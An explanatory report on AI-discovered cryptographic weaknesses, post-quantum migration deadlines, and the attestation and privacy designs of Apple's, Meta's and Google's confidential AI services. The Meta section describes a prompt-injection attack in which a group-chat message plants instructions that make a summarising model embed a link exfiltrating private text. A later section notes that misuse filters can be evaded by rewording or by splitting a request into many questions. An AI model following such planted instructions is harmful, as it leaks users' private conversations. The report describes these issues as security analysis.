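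### HAWK and 1024-bit RSA

HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard for post-quantum signatures. In July, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found improved attacks on HAWK and on a shortened version of AES, neither of which affected systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). One researcher and the model worked for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, to effectively halve HAWK's key strength, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Breaking a 128-bit key would then take 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. The AES attack works only when the cipher runs fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard requires, so it doesn't weaken the memory or bulk traffic encryption in a serving system.

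No AI service depended on HAWK, but the result affects how much trust other algorithms deserve. Experts had examined HAWK for two years, and that much human review now looks like weaker evidence of security than it did in 2025.

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, a key size long out of date. One gets around older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). AMD's attestation certificates use 4,096-bit keys, so the finding matters to an AI service only if another component still uses a 1024-bit key.

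### The lattice papers

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An internal Claude model found the results, and AI models then wrote proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, who published their assessment also on 30 November.

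The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind whose regular pattern keeps ML-KEM's keys small. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks. This doesn't make it faster at the sizes people use. Suppose, using invented figures with the right general form, that the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n and the new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2⁶⁴⁰.

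| Problem size | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁶⁴⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps |
| 8,192 | 2⁸¹⁹² steps | 2¹⁶⁹⁰ steps |

The new attack is far slower than the old one at the smallest size but faster at the larger sizes. Doubling the problem size from 4,096 to 8,192 multiplies the new attack's work by 2²⁵⁰ and the old attack's by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

The first row of the table describes the position of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the attack's scale "galactic" and finds that it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. The Tech Portal puts the CIRG panel's estimate at a minimum of a 302-digit number of quantum operations, or about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system,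 and no quantum improvement against unstructured lattices, which lack the regular pattern. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

People disagree about whether this is good news. Anthropic said it had tried and failed to extend the method to deployed systems, but it also called the result "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future", as quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the Go programming language, is more optimistic. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he argues that the laboratories are evidently looking hard at ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and that this is the best they found. This is reasonable, but it covers only what today's models could find, and CIRG expects others to improve the attack in the near future. It remains unclear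 whether any improvement will reduce the work needed to attack real key sizes.

CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old algorithms with far fewer resources than the new ones. It also advises choosing the highest security level each application can support. For key exchange that is ML-KEM-1024, which adds 864 bytes to the two messages compared with ML-KEM-768, an increase an AI service can easily handle. But larger keys add less protection against an attack like this one, because the computation it needs grows more slowly with key size, so CIRG's other advice seems more important. It encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, systems that can swap algorithms quickly, and more standards based on diverse designs.

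### The weaknesses nobody has named

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they were the source. Each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The two companies state that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, the methods they used or the exact dates of discovery.

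Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave some independent confirmation, telling journalists that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use. He had learned of it through classified channels and would not say whether it involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

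Valsorda, who gives the most detailed guess about the algorithms, thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and X25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 and for several other old schemes, but it did not list RSA. It accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a temporary basis for root keys. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because nobody has announced the progress in quantum hardware that a quantum attack would need.

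One weakness in this inference is that the NSA described its list as algorithms that its existing standards do not approve, and P-256 would be on that list without any new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened. Other hints support Valsorda's view, though. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier said a source he trusts had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. According to thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256.

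It is less clear whether RSA is at risk. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whose company received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, takes the NSA's acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring (*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026). A weakness in 256-bit curves is the most likely explanation for the public evidence, but it remains a guess.

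| Finding | What it affects | What it leaves standing | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | One candidate signature scheme that nobody had deployed | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Anthropic's account of the attack |
| 1024-bit RSA, early November | Old, short RSA keys | The larger keys in attestation certificates | Google DeepMind's announcement |
| Lattice papers, 30 November | Long-term confidence in structured lattices | ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their real sizes, and unstructured lattices | Four papers with computer-checked proofs |
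| Joint statement, 5 December | Unnamed algorithms in current use | The US post-quantum standards | Almost no technical detail |

### What the two late findings mean for an AI service

The lattice papers concern the algorithms that AI services are moving to, and a service could respond to them by planning for another change of algorithm in a few years. The joint statement concerns the algorithms that many parts of the system still use, and is a reason to finish the current change sooner.

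Suppose Valsorda is right and someone can break a 256-bit curve with an ordinary computer at great expense. If the patient's phone uses X25519 alone, anyone who recorded her question and can pay for the attack could read it without waiting for a quantum computer. If the phone uses the common hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, ML-KEM still protects the question, but the curve would offer much less protection if ML-KEM were broken. A hybrid with P-384 or with a post-quantum scheme based on different mathematics would be closer to what CIRG recommends.

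Attestation may be at greater risk than the prompts. Intel's reports and certificates rely on P-256, while the NSA temporarily allows the algorithms behind AMD's and the H100's. The interposer attacks needed physical access to at least one genuine machine, but someone who could break P-256 would need only Intel's public root key to certify fake processors.

Such an attack would also be more cost-effective for forgery than for reading recorded traffic. Each TLS connection makes its own temporary keys, so if breaking one key costs $1 million, reading 1,000 recorded questions could cost up to $1 billion. Breaking Intel's root key once would let the attacker forge reports for as long as phones trusted that root. Some of the work might carry over between keys on the same curve, which would make bulk reading cheaper. Even so, an expensive attack that runs on ordinary computers makes post-quantum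 signatures more urgent than they were when the only threat was a future quantum computer. Valsorda still puts key exchange first, but writes that post-quantum authentication "went from a later thing to a now thing".

Secrecy makes this hard to plan for. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, and they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Soghoian objects that everyone else has to work from fragments of information, and that a panicked migration could take important systems down. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and calls the migration a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Both of Soghoian's concerns apply to a service that uses TDX. Its engineers can't tell whether Intel's signatures are still sound, and hurried changes to the code that checks them could introduce mistakes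 of the kind behind several of the attested TLS advisories.

Bellovin points out that the NSA guards secrets for 75 years or more, but he doesn't much mind who reads his shopping history in 75 years. The patient's question is closer to the NSA's secrets, because it could matter to her, and perhaps to her child, for decades.

### Government guidance and deadlines

In its notice of 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to accelerate the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the actions, which include making an inventory of every public-key algorithm in use and giving priority to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust. The NSA warned that these two may be difficult or impossible to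 update after the equipment is bought. AI companies that buy servers face the same problem, because the keys that chip makers build into processors and GPUs will stay in place for the life of the machines.

On the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggests reading "immediate" and "widespread" separately, because an attack could be possible today for the few organisations able to pay for it. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare and Google, endorsed the guidance in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

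NIST (2026), the US standards agency, followed with a statement on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's research and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It urged organisations to speed up migration, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and called for a reassessment of how long the quantum-vulnerable algorithms will remain adequate. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST also plans to retire those algorithms sooner than planned but has given no dates. Soghoian observes that NIST's confidence seems to rest on the published lattice work and that its statement does not address the private disclosures.

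Britain kept its existing timetable. Whitehouse called it sufficient to manage the risk but encouraged organisations that can move faster to do so. The NCSC also advised organisations to find out their cloud providers' plans. This is sensible for anyone who rents protected servers, because the provider decides when to replace the hardware.

The American deadlines date from 23 June 2026, when the White House issued Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. The order put the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the National Cyber Director in charge of coordinating the federal migration (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) implements the order for civilian agencies and excludes national security systems.

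| Who set the target | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US government, June 2026 | Key exchange in agencies' high-value and high-impact systems | End of 2030 |
| US government, June 2026 | Signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 |
| US government, June 2026 | Agencies' remaining systems, depending on risk and available products | 2035 |
| Britain's NCSC | Highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 |
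| Britain's NCSC | Whole migration | 2035 |
| European Union | High-risk systems, including critical infrastructure | End of 2030 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, with critical ones sooner | First half of 2027 |

The American dates bind federal agencies, not chatbot companies, but they will probably influence what chip makers and cloud providers sell to everyone. The officials who set them were thinking mainly of quantum computers. If an attack that runs on ordinary computers already exists, the 2031 date for signatures is late, and NIST's promised revision may move it earlier.

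### Key exchange first, signatures later

Key exchange has moved much faster than signatures. Ivezic's (2026) *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* summarises a study by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, which found that post-quantum key exchange was already shipping while signatures lagged. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports Whitehouse's figure that 70% of internet traffic in the UK already has post-quantum protection. That figure covers traffic in general, so it does not show whether traffic is protected behind a load balancer or between a virtual machine and its GPU.

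Key exchange was easier to migrate than signatures because two computers can agree on a new method as soon as both have updated software. Signatures need new root keys, new certificates, and new software in every device that checks them. Valsorda writes that certificates signed with ML-DSA are far less available than hybrid key exchange. Even after these certificates arrive, authentication stays weak until the last vulnerable root is removed.

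Hardware is further behind. The Trusted Computing Group, which writes the standards for the TPMs that Proof of Cloud relies on, has now defined the requirements for a quantum-safe TPM. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* describes two labels. A "PQC-ready" TPM implements version 1.07 of the group's PC profile, while a "PQC-upgradable" one does not yet but can be updated to do so. The group plans to certify products but has not started, so for now buyers have to ask vendors for evidence. A quantum-safe TPM would not change the processor's own attestation signature.

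Intel has announced post-quantum cryptography and improved attestation for TDX, along with TDX Connect, which extends TDX protection to attached devices such as GPUs. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel gave no dates for any of them. Intel also plans to support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, so verifiers may have to deal with old hardware for years after post-quantum signatures arrive.

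Anthropic and OpenAI have set the most ambitious target, having moved their migration forward "from several years out". The target covers their own systems, and they can change much of a serving system themselves, including the connection to the user, the encryption of the weights key and the certificates for internal services. But they cannot make an existing Intel processor sign its reports with ML-DSA. By mid-2027, a laboratory could therefore have post-quantum encryption everywhere its own software runs and still depend on elliptic curves to prove that its machines are genuine.

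### Checking reports that carry old signatures

Until new chips arrive, an attestation verifier can require the report to include a hash of the TEE's ML-KEM key. This keeps a later forgery from exposing today's prompts, so the remaining risk is that a forger impersonates the server during the connection.

A verifier already compares software versions and debug settings with a policy, and it could also check every signature algorithm in the certificate chain. A policy that followed the NSA's temporary allowance would accept P-384 and RSA of at least 3,072 bits, which admits AMD's processors and NVIDIA's H100 but rejects every TDX machine. Rejecting them all is drastic on present evidence, and AMD's processors have a worse record of published attacks by hostile hosts. For most users a warning seems more proportionate than a refusal, though the owner of very valuable weights might reasonably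 be stricter.

The GPU's stronger signature cannot make up for the processor's weak one, because a forger can pair a false processor report with a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere, as in TEE.fail.

A list of approved machines helps less against a broken root key than against stolen keys. A stolen key is tied to its own processor's number, but someone who had broken Intel's root key could write a certificate with any number, including that of an approved machine. The list should therefore contain each chip's public key as well as its number. The organisation that keeps the list could sign it with ML-DSA now, because this needs no new hardware. An attacker would then have to break the key of an approved chip, which is still only one key but would not work for every processor Intel has made.

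Operators could go further and use the old signature only once, when a server enters service. The protected program would create its own ML-DSA key. Staff, or preferably an outside witness, would check the processor's report over a private connection inside the data centre and sign the program's new public key with ML-DSA. Phones would then check this ML-DSA signature on each connection. But users would have to trust whoever did the check, staff would have to repeat it whenever the program restarts and makes a new key, and an interposer might still extract the key from memory.

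The NSA advises owners to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. This suits the release of model weights well, because an outsider with a forged report cannot present it to a key service that accepts requests only over a private network from known servers. The advice would be much harder to apply to a public chatbot, which has to accept connections from phones anywhere. There the ordinary certificate check gives some of the same protection against outsiders, since a forger would also need the service's certificate key. It does not protect against the operator, who already has that key.

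Once chips can sign with ML-DSA, the verifier has to stop accepting the old P-256 signatures. A phone that accepts both is only as safe as the weaker one, because a forger can present a P-256 report. The operator would have to retire or replace its older servers first, and the app on the patient's phone would need an update that removes the old roots.

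## Deployed private AI services and what outsiders can check

An attestation report identifies the program on a server, but it doesn't show whether that program keeps prompts, whether staff can log in, or whether the company can send one person's questions to a machine of its choice. Apple, Meta and Google run public services that are meant to prevent all three. Evidence that they do comes from what each company publishes and from the security firms that Meta and Google hired.

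### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

iPhones handle small AI tasks themselves and send larger ones to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple launched in 2024 on servers with its own chips. Apple wanted the machines to enforce its promises, so that users need not rely on staff following rules. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, a speaker named Mortensen illustrates the difference with remote login. A rule against it leaves the way in open, while removing the login software closes it.

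Suppose the patient asks her iPhone about her antidepressant and the question needs a larger model. Her phone checks the certificates and measurements of several PCC servers, then encrypts the question to their public keys. The load balancers on the way cannot decrypt it.

The server should keep no user data after answering a request. Apple says that a security chip, the Secure Enclave, creates a new random encryption key for the server's disk at every restart and does not save the old one, so nobody can read what the server wrote before the restart. The program that runs the model deletes each request's data after answering. The server also regularly recycles the memory areas that handle user data, in case a bug left some of that data behind.

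Administrators cannot log in remotely and have no debugging tools. The server has no general-purpose logging, and only log entries of kinds that Apple defined and reviewed in advance can leave it. The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while it is running.

These measures may not stop someone who has physically tampered with one server and wants the patient's question sent there. Apple therefore tries to hide the sender's identity from the equipment that routes requests. The request first goes to a relay run by another company, which sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. The relay then passes the request to Apple's equipment without the address.

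PCC still has to check that each request is legitimate. It does this with single-use tokens and blind signatures, in which the signer cannot see what it is signing. The toy RSA key from the StackWarp example, with public numbers 33 and 3, shows how this works.

1. The phone picks a token, 2, and a random blinding number, 5. It computes 2 × 5³ = 250, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 33, and sends 19 to the signing server.
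2. The server checks that the device is genuine and signs 19 with its private key. The result is 13.
3. The phone removes the blinding by multiplying by 20, which undoes multiplication by 5 because 5 × 20 = 100 leaves a remainder of 1. Since 13 × 20 = 260, it gets 29.
4. The phone later sends 2 and 29 through the relay. Anyone can check that 29³ leaves a remainder of 2, so the signature is valid.

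The signing server handled only 19 and 13. Those numbers cannot be linked to 2 and 29, because any other token would also match them with a different blinding number. Even a quantum computer could not trace a token back to a phone, though it could forge new tokens.

The load balancer selects a small group of servers without receiving the user's identity, and the phone encrypts the question so that only those servers can decrypt it. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attacker controls 5 of 10,000 servers and each question is encrypted for 20 of them. The chance that the group includes a compromised server is about 20 × 5 ÷ 10,000, or 1%, and the attacker can't choose which users are affected.

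Apple also takes high-resolution images of each server's parts before sealing it and inspects it again on arrival at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. These checks address tampering during delivery, which most TEE designs leave to the operator.

The main objection is that Apple makes the chips, certifies them, and writes both the server software and the phone software that checks the server. *OpenPcc* criticises the design because the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) raises the separate question of whether Apple will one day use the system to train models.

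The move into Google's data centres in June 2026 partly answers the first objection, because Intel, NVIDIA and Google now supply the hardware. Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to pass off a fake server. An append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the fleet, which should also exclude processors that an attacker runs elsewhere.

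Apple's design requires the host's software to be measured and published, whereas an ordinary TEE design assumes that the host is hostile. This helps against side channels, because a host running the published software can't track a tokenizer's memory unless someone alters that software. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for this purpose. In June, Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

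### How a public log exposes an altered build

Apple records the measurement of every PCC release in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can edit without detection. Such logs usually hash each entry, then hash the results in pairs until one top hash remains. With four releases A, B, C and D, the log combines the hashes of A and B, does the same for C and D, then combines the two results. To confirm that C is in the log, a phone needs only the hash of D, the combined hash of A and B, and the top hash. Removing B later would change the top hash, so anyone who had saved the old one would notice.

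Suppose the company secretly adds code that copies every question mentioning pregnancy to a file its staff can read. The honest build's measurement starts with 27e0 and the altered one's with 9c41. The company has three options:

- **Leave 9c41 out of the log.** Phones will not send questions to servers running it.
- **Add 9c41 to the log.** Researchers see a release they didn't expect and can compare its software with the previous one.
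- **Show the patient's phone a false copy of the log.** The false copy has a different top hash, so this works only if nobody compares the top hashes that different phones receive.

A public log of software releases is most useful when outsiders inspect the software it lists. Apple promises to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related updates are available. An altered build logged on 1 March could therefore handle users' questions until 30 May before outsiders could examine it. Even then they might miss the change, because a few altered lines in a large program are hard to find and could look like an ordinary mistake. If nobody checks, the log doesn't stop an altered build from running, but it preserves evidence that may deter a company worried about later discovery.

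Checks against public logs can be skipped, as happens with web certificates. Browsers accept a signed promise that a certificate is in a public log, but Sachde points out that they do not confirm every such promise, so users have to rely on the log operators.

Apple offers rewards starting at $50,000 to encourage outside checks of Private Cloud Compute (PCC), and publishes source code for the components that create and check attestations, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. Researchers can also run a version of the PCC software on a Mac. But Apple publishes only part of the source, so they can't rebuild the whole system and compare the hashes, and have to work from compiled programs, which are much harder to read.

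Outsiders also can't always reproduce the code that runs beneath the service. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) describes Intel's TDX modules as having reproducible builds, but in 2025 CENSUS found no way to rebuild the module and match its hash.

The phone's checks are another weak point because the company being checked usually writes them. An app update could make a phone accept servers that are not in the log. The server log would not show that change, though researchers can also examine the app.

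### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, but summarising them on ordinary servers would let Meta read them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that avoids this. The phone sends the chosen messages through a relay to confidential virtual machines, which use protected GPUs to run the model and keep nothing once the session ends. Fastly runs the relay, and Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes a later use of the system for private conversations with Meta's chatbot.

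Meta hired two security firms to examine the system before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, 8 of them high-severity. NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 issues from a review of 115 person-days.

Several issues would have let an attacker defeat the protection while attestation still passed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of them:

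- The virtual machine loaded a settings file after the processor had measured it. A Meta insider could have added a line that made the server load malicious code.
- The measurement did not cover the tables that describe the machine's hardware. A hostile host could have invented a device with access to protected memory.
- The phone believed the security patch level that the firmware reported and did not compare it with AMD's signed certificate. Old, vulnerable firmware could have claimed to be current.
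- The attestation report contained no fresh value. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have reused its report and keys indefinitely on a fake server.

Bakos Lang and colleagues also found a flaw that would have let Meta identify who sent a request despite the relay. Meta supplied the public key that phones used to encrypt the outer layer of their requests. It could have given the patient's phone a unique key and recognized any request encrypted with it as hers. Phones now get the key through a third party.

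Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues Trail of Bits found and partly fixed 4 before launch. The other 8 were minor, and Meta explained why it left them. It also fixed 16 of the 21 issues NCC Group found. The reviews and fixes make the finished service considerably more credible, but they also suggest that companies building similar systems without such a review will ship similar mistakes, as Trail of Bits expects. Trail of Bits' own review missed the relay attack on the attested connection, so even a good audit doesn't guarantee that a service is secure.

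Even with every fix in place, users must still take some things on trust. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta and not with its users, so mainly the risk to their reputations discourages them from colluding with Meta. The WhatsApp app's source code is not public, and Trail of Bits reports that outsiders still could not fully reproduce the server images. AMD has no way to revoke a single chip's certificate, so Meta publishes a list of its approved servers in an outside log.

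The summaries can also leak data even when the TEE works correctly. A member of a group chat could send a message containing instructions for the model, and the model might then include in the summary a link that carries private text to the attacker. Bakos Lang and colleagues list this attack among their findings.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's service, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models for phone features that use private information such as screen content. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes front-end servers running in AMD confidential virtual machines and models running on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The TPUs are not TEEs in the usual sense, but Google says its hardened platform gives them comparable protection.

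The phone relies on Google to check the servers. The phone holds a fixed public key, and Google's internal key store uses the matching private key only for servers approved by Borg Prime, Google's central task manager, which first verifies their attestation reports. NCC Group also reviewed this design. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude that one dishonest employee could not expose user data, but that Google could if it decided to "as a whole organization". For example, Google could have Borg Prime approve an altered server that also sent the prompts elsewhere.

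Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable because Google builds the chips that process the readable text. Their argument holds for a secret channel in the hardware, but it is less convincing for altered software, because phones could check the servers' measurements against a public log themselves, as Apple's phones do.

Google publishes only the hashes of its server programs, so an outsider can see that a program has changed but not how. During NCC Group's review, auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to follow the checks. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. The signatures that endorse Google's software use P-256, so Google has another reason to follow the December warnings about older algorithms.

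The review took 100 person-days and produced 11 findings, none above medium risk. One medium-risk finding was that if the patient were the only person to request a token in a given minute, Google could guess that the anonymous request arriving just afterwards was hers. Google replies that its many users make such matching difficult, which is reasonable at busy times.

The low risk ratings depend partly on what NCC Group could see. The AMD-based platform and the phone apps were outside its scope. To check that programs did not save users' data when they crashed, the auditors watched over a shared screen as Google's staff crashed them. The auditors reported no sign of deception, but an outsider can't repeat this test.

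### Microsoft, OpenPcc and the comparison

Lee and colleagues list Microsoft, Meta and Google as companies that deploy confidential inference on a large scale. Business customers can rent protected machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud, as Chrapek and colleagues did for their benchmark. A hospital that runs its own model on these machines decides which code to publish and whether to use a relay, so a patient would have to judge the hospital's service as well as Microsoft's machines.

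*OpenPcc* is an open-source prototype without a public user base. It separates the roles that Apple combines. Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the hardware, the service provider runs it, and anyone can rebuild the software. The gateway that routes requests never has the decryption keys.

The *OpenPcc* paper grades six other designs on seven properties and gives its own design full marks on all seven. The grades need some caution, because Google gets full marks for having a third party vouch for its hardware, while the text criticises Google for vouching for the hardware itself. *OpenPcc* uses one elliptic-curve key for as long as a server keeps running, so, as described, anyone who stole or computed that key could also decrypt questions recorded earlier.

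| Service | Hardware | Who holds the attestation roots | Is the code public? | Does a relay hide the address? | Post-quantum key exchange | Published audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC, own data centres | Apple chips | Apple | All server programs, some source | Yes, a third party's | Not specified in the 2024 design | No commissioned audit in its design documents. Researchers can test it for rewards. |
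| Apple PCC on Google Cloud | Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell, Google Titan | At least two independent vendors for sensitive parts | All programs promised, open-source host software | Same requirement as above | Not specified in the June announcement | Access to live research servers promised |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA GPUs | AMD and NVIDIA | Server images and some source promised | Yes, Fastly's | No for the outer layer in 2025, which used Curve25519 | Trail of Bits: 28 issues, 8 high. Bakos Lang and colleagues: 21 issues. |
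| Google Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP, Google TPUs | AMD and Google | Hashes of server programs, some open libraries | Yes, Cloudflare's and Fastly's | No in 2025, which used Diffie-Hellman | Anderson and colleagues: 11 findings, 3 medium |
| Protected machines on Microsoft Azure | AMD and NVIDIA H100 in Chrapek and colleagues' test | AMD and NVIDIA | The customer decides | The customer decides | The customer decides | Depends on the customer's service |
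| *OpenPcc* prototype | Intel TDX, NVIDIA H100 | Intel and NVIDIA | Yes | Yes, in the design | No, elliptic curve | Its developers' own tests |

Google's 2025 design had no second algorithm to protect recorded requests if someone breaks the elliptic curve.

### What ordinary chatbots do by default

The best-known chatbots do not offer these protections by default. OpenAI's servers process readable text, and the company normally keeps abuse logs for its API for up to 30 days.

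Anthropic's 2025 paper on trusted virtual machines describes a possible design, not the system that answers Claude's users. Google's Private AI Compute serves particular phone features and is separate from the ordinary Gemini chatbot. The 2026 commentary *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* describes Meta's product as the first major consumer AI service to offer this kind of confidentiality, at least on its face.

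Users of the other chatbots therefore depend on the companies' policies. Asad and colleagues write that contracts are still the dominant protection for data and models on other people's machines. A hospital can sue under a contract after a leak, but the contract doesn't stop the provider's employees from reading the hospital's data.

At a conference in June 2026, Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, ranked cloud AI services on four levels. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Level 0 covers services that rely mostly on policy, while Level 3 requires defences against side channels and tampering in the hardware supply chain. The scale is useful, but Apple designed it, and it gives higher ranks to services with the features Apple chose to build.

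### Looking for misuse without reading prompts

Companies usually detect misuse by reading prompts. The private services can't do that, and they have tried three other methods.

Google's token server limits how many requests each device can make. It sees which device is asking and counts its requests, but it never sees the questions. This stops someone from flooding the service, though Anderson and colleagues warn that a malicious app could use up an honest user's allowance. Someone who extracted the keys from a phone could also get around the limit.

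Google and Meta run filters inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Google's safety modules check answers against its policies and look for copyrighted text. Meta checks each summary with a second model, Output Guard, which runs in its own TEE. Cloudflare's log includes hashes of the instructions that Meta gives its models, so a changed instruction would show up there. But Output Guard's weights are private, and outsiders can't test what it blocks.

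They also collect statistics without collecting conversations. Google says that when a feature needs usage data, protected software combines many users' records and releases only anonymous totals. For example, a company could learn that its filter blocked twice as many answers this week as last without learning whose answers they were.

These methods work poorly against patient attackers. Someone could plan a fraud through 40 questions that each look harmless. An ordinary service can link those questions through the user's account. In Google's design, each new prompt needs a new session, and Anderson and colleagues write that nobody can detect whether two requests came from the same user. If the filter blocks an answer, the person can reword the question and retry without anyone counting the attempts. This weakness matters little for summaries of a user's own messages, but much more for a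 general chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

A service could let its filter send suspicious conversations to human reviewers. If the published measurement covered the filter's code and weights, outsiders could check under what conditions this happens. But the rule would deliberately create a way for private text to leave the TEE, and the filter would make mistakes. It could easily flag an innocent question that mentions both a drug and a pregnancy. If it wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, a service with 10 million conversations a day would send reviewers 1,000 innocent ones.
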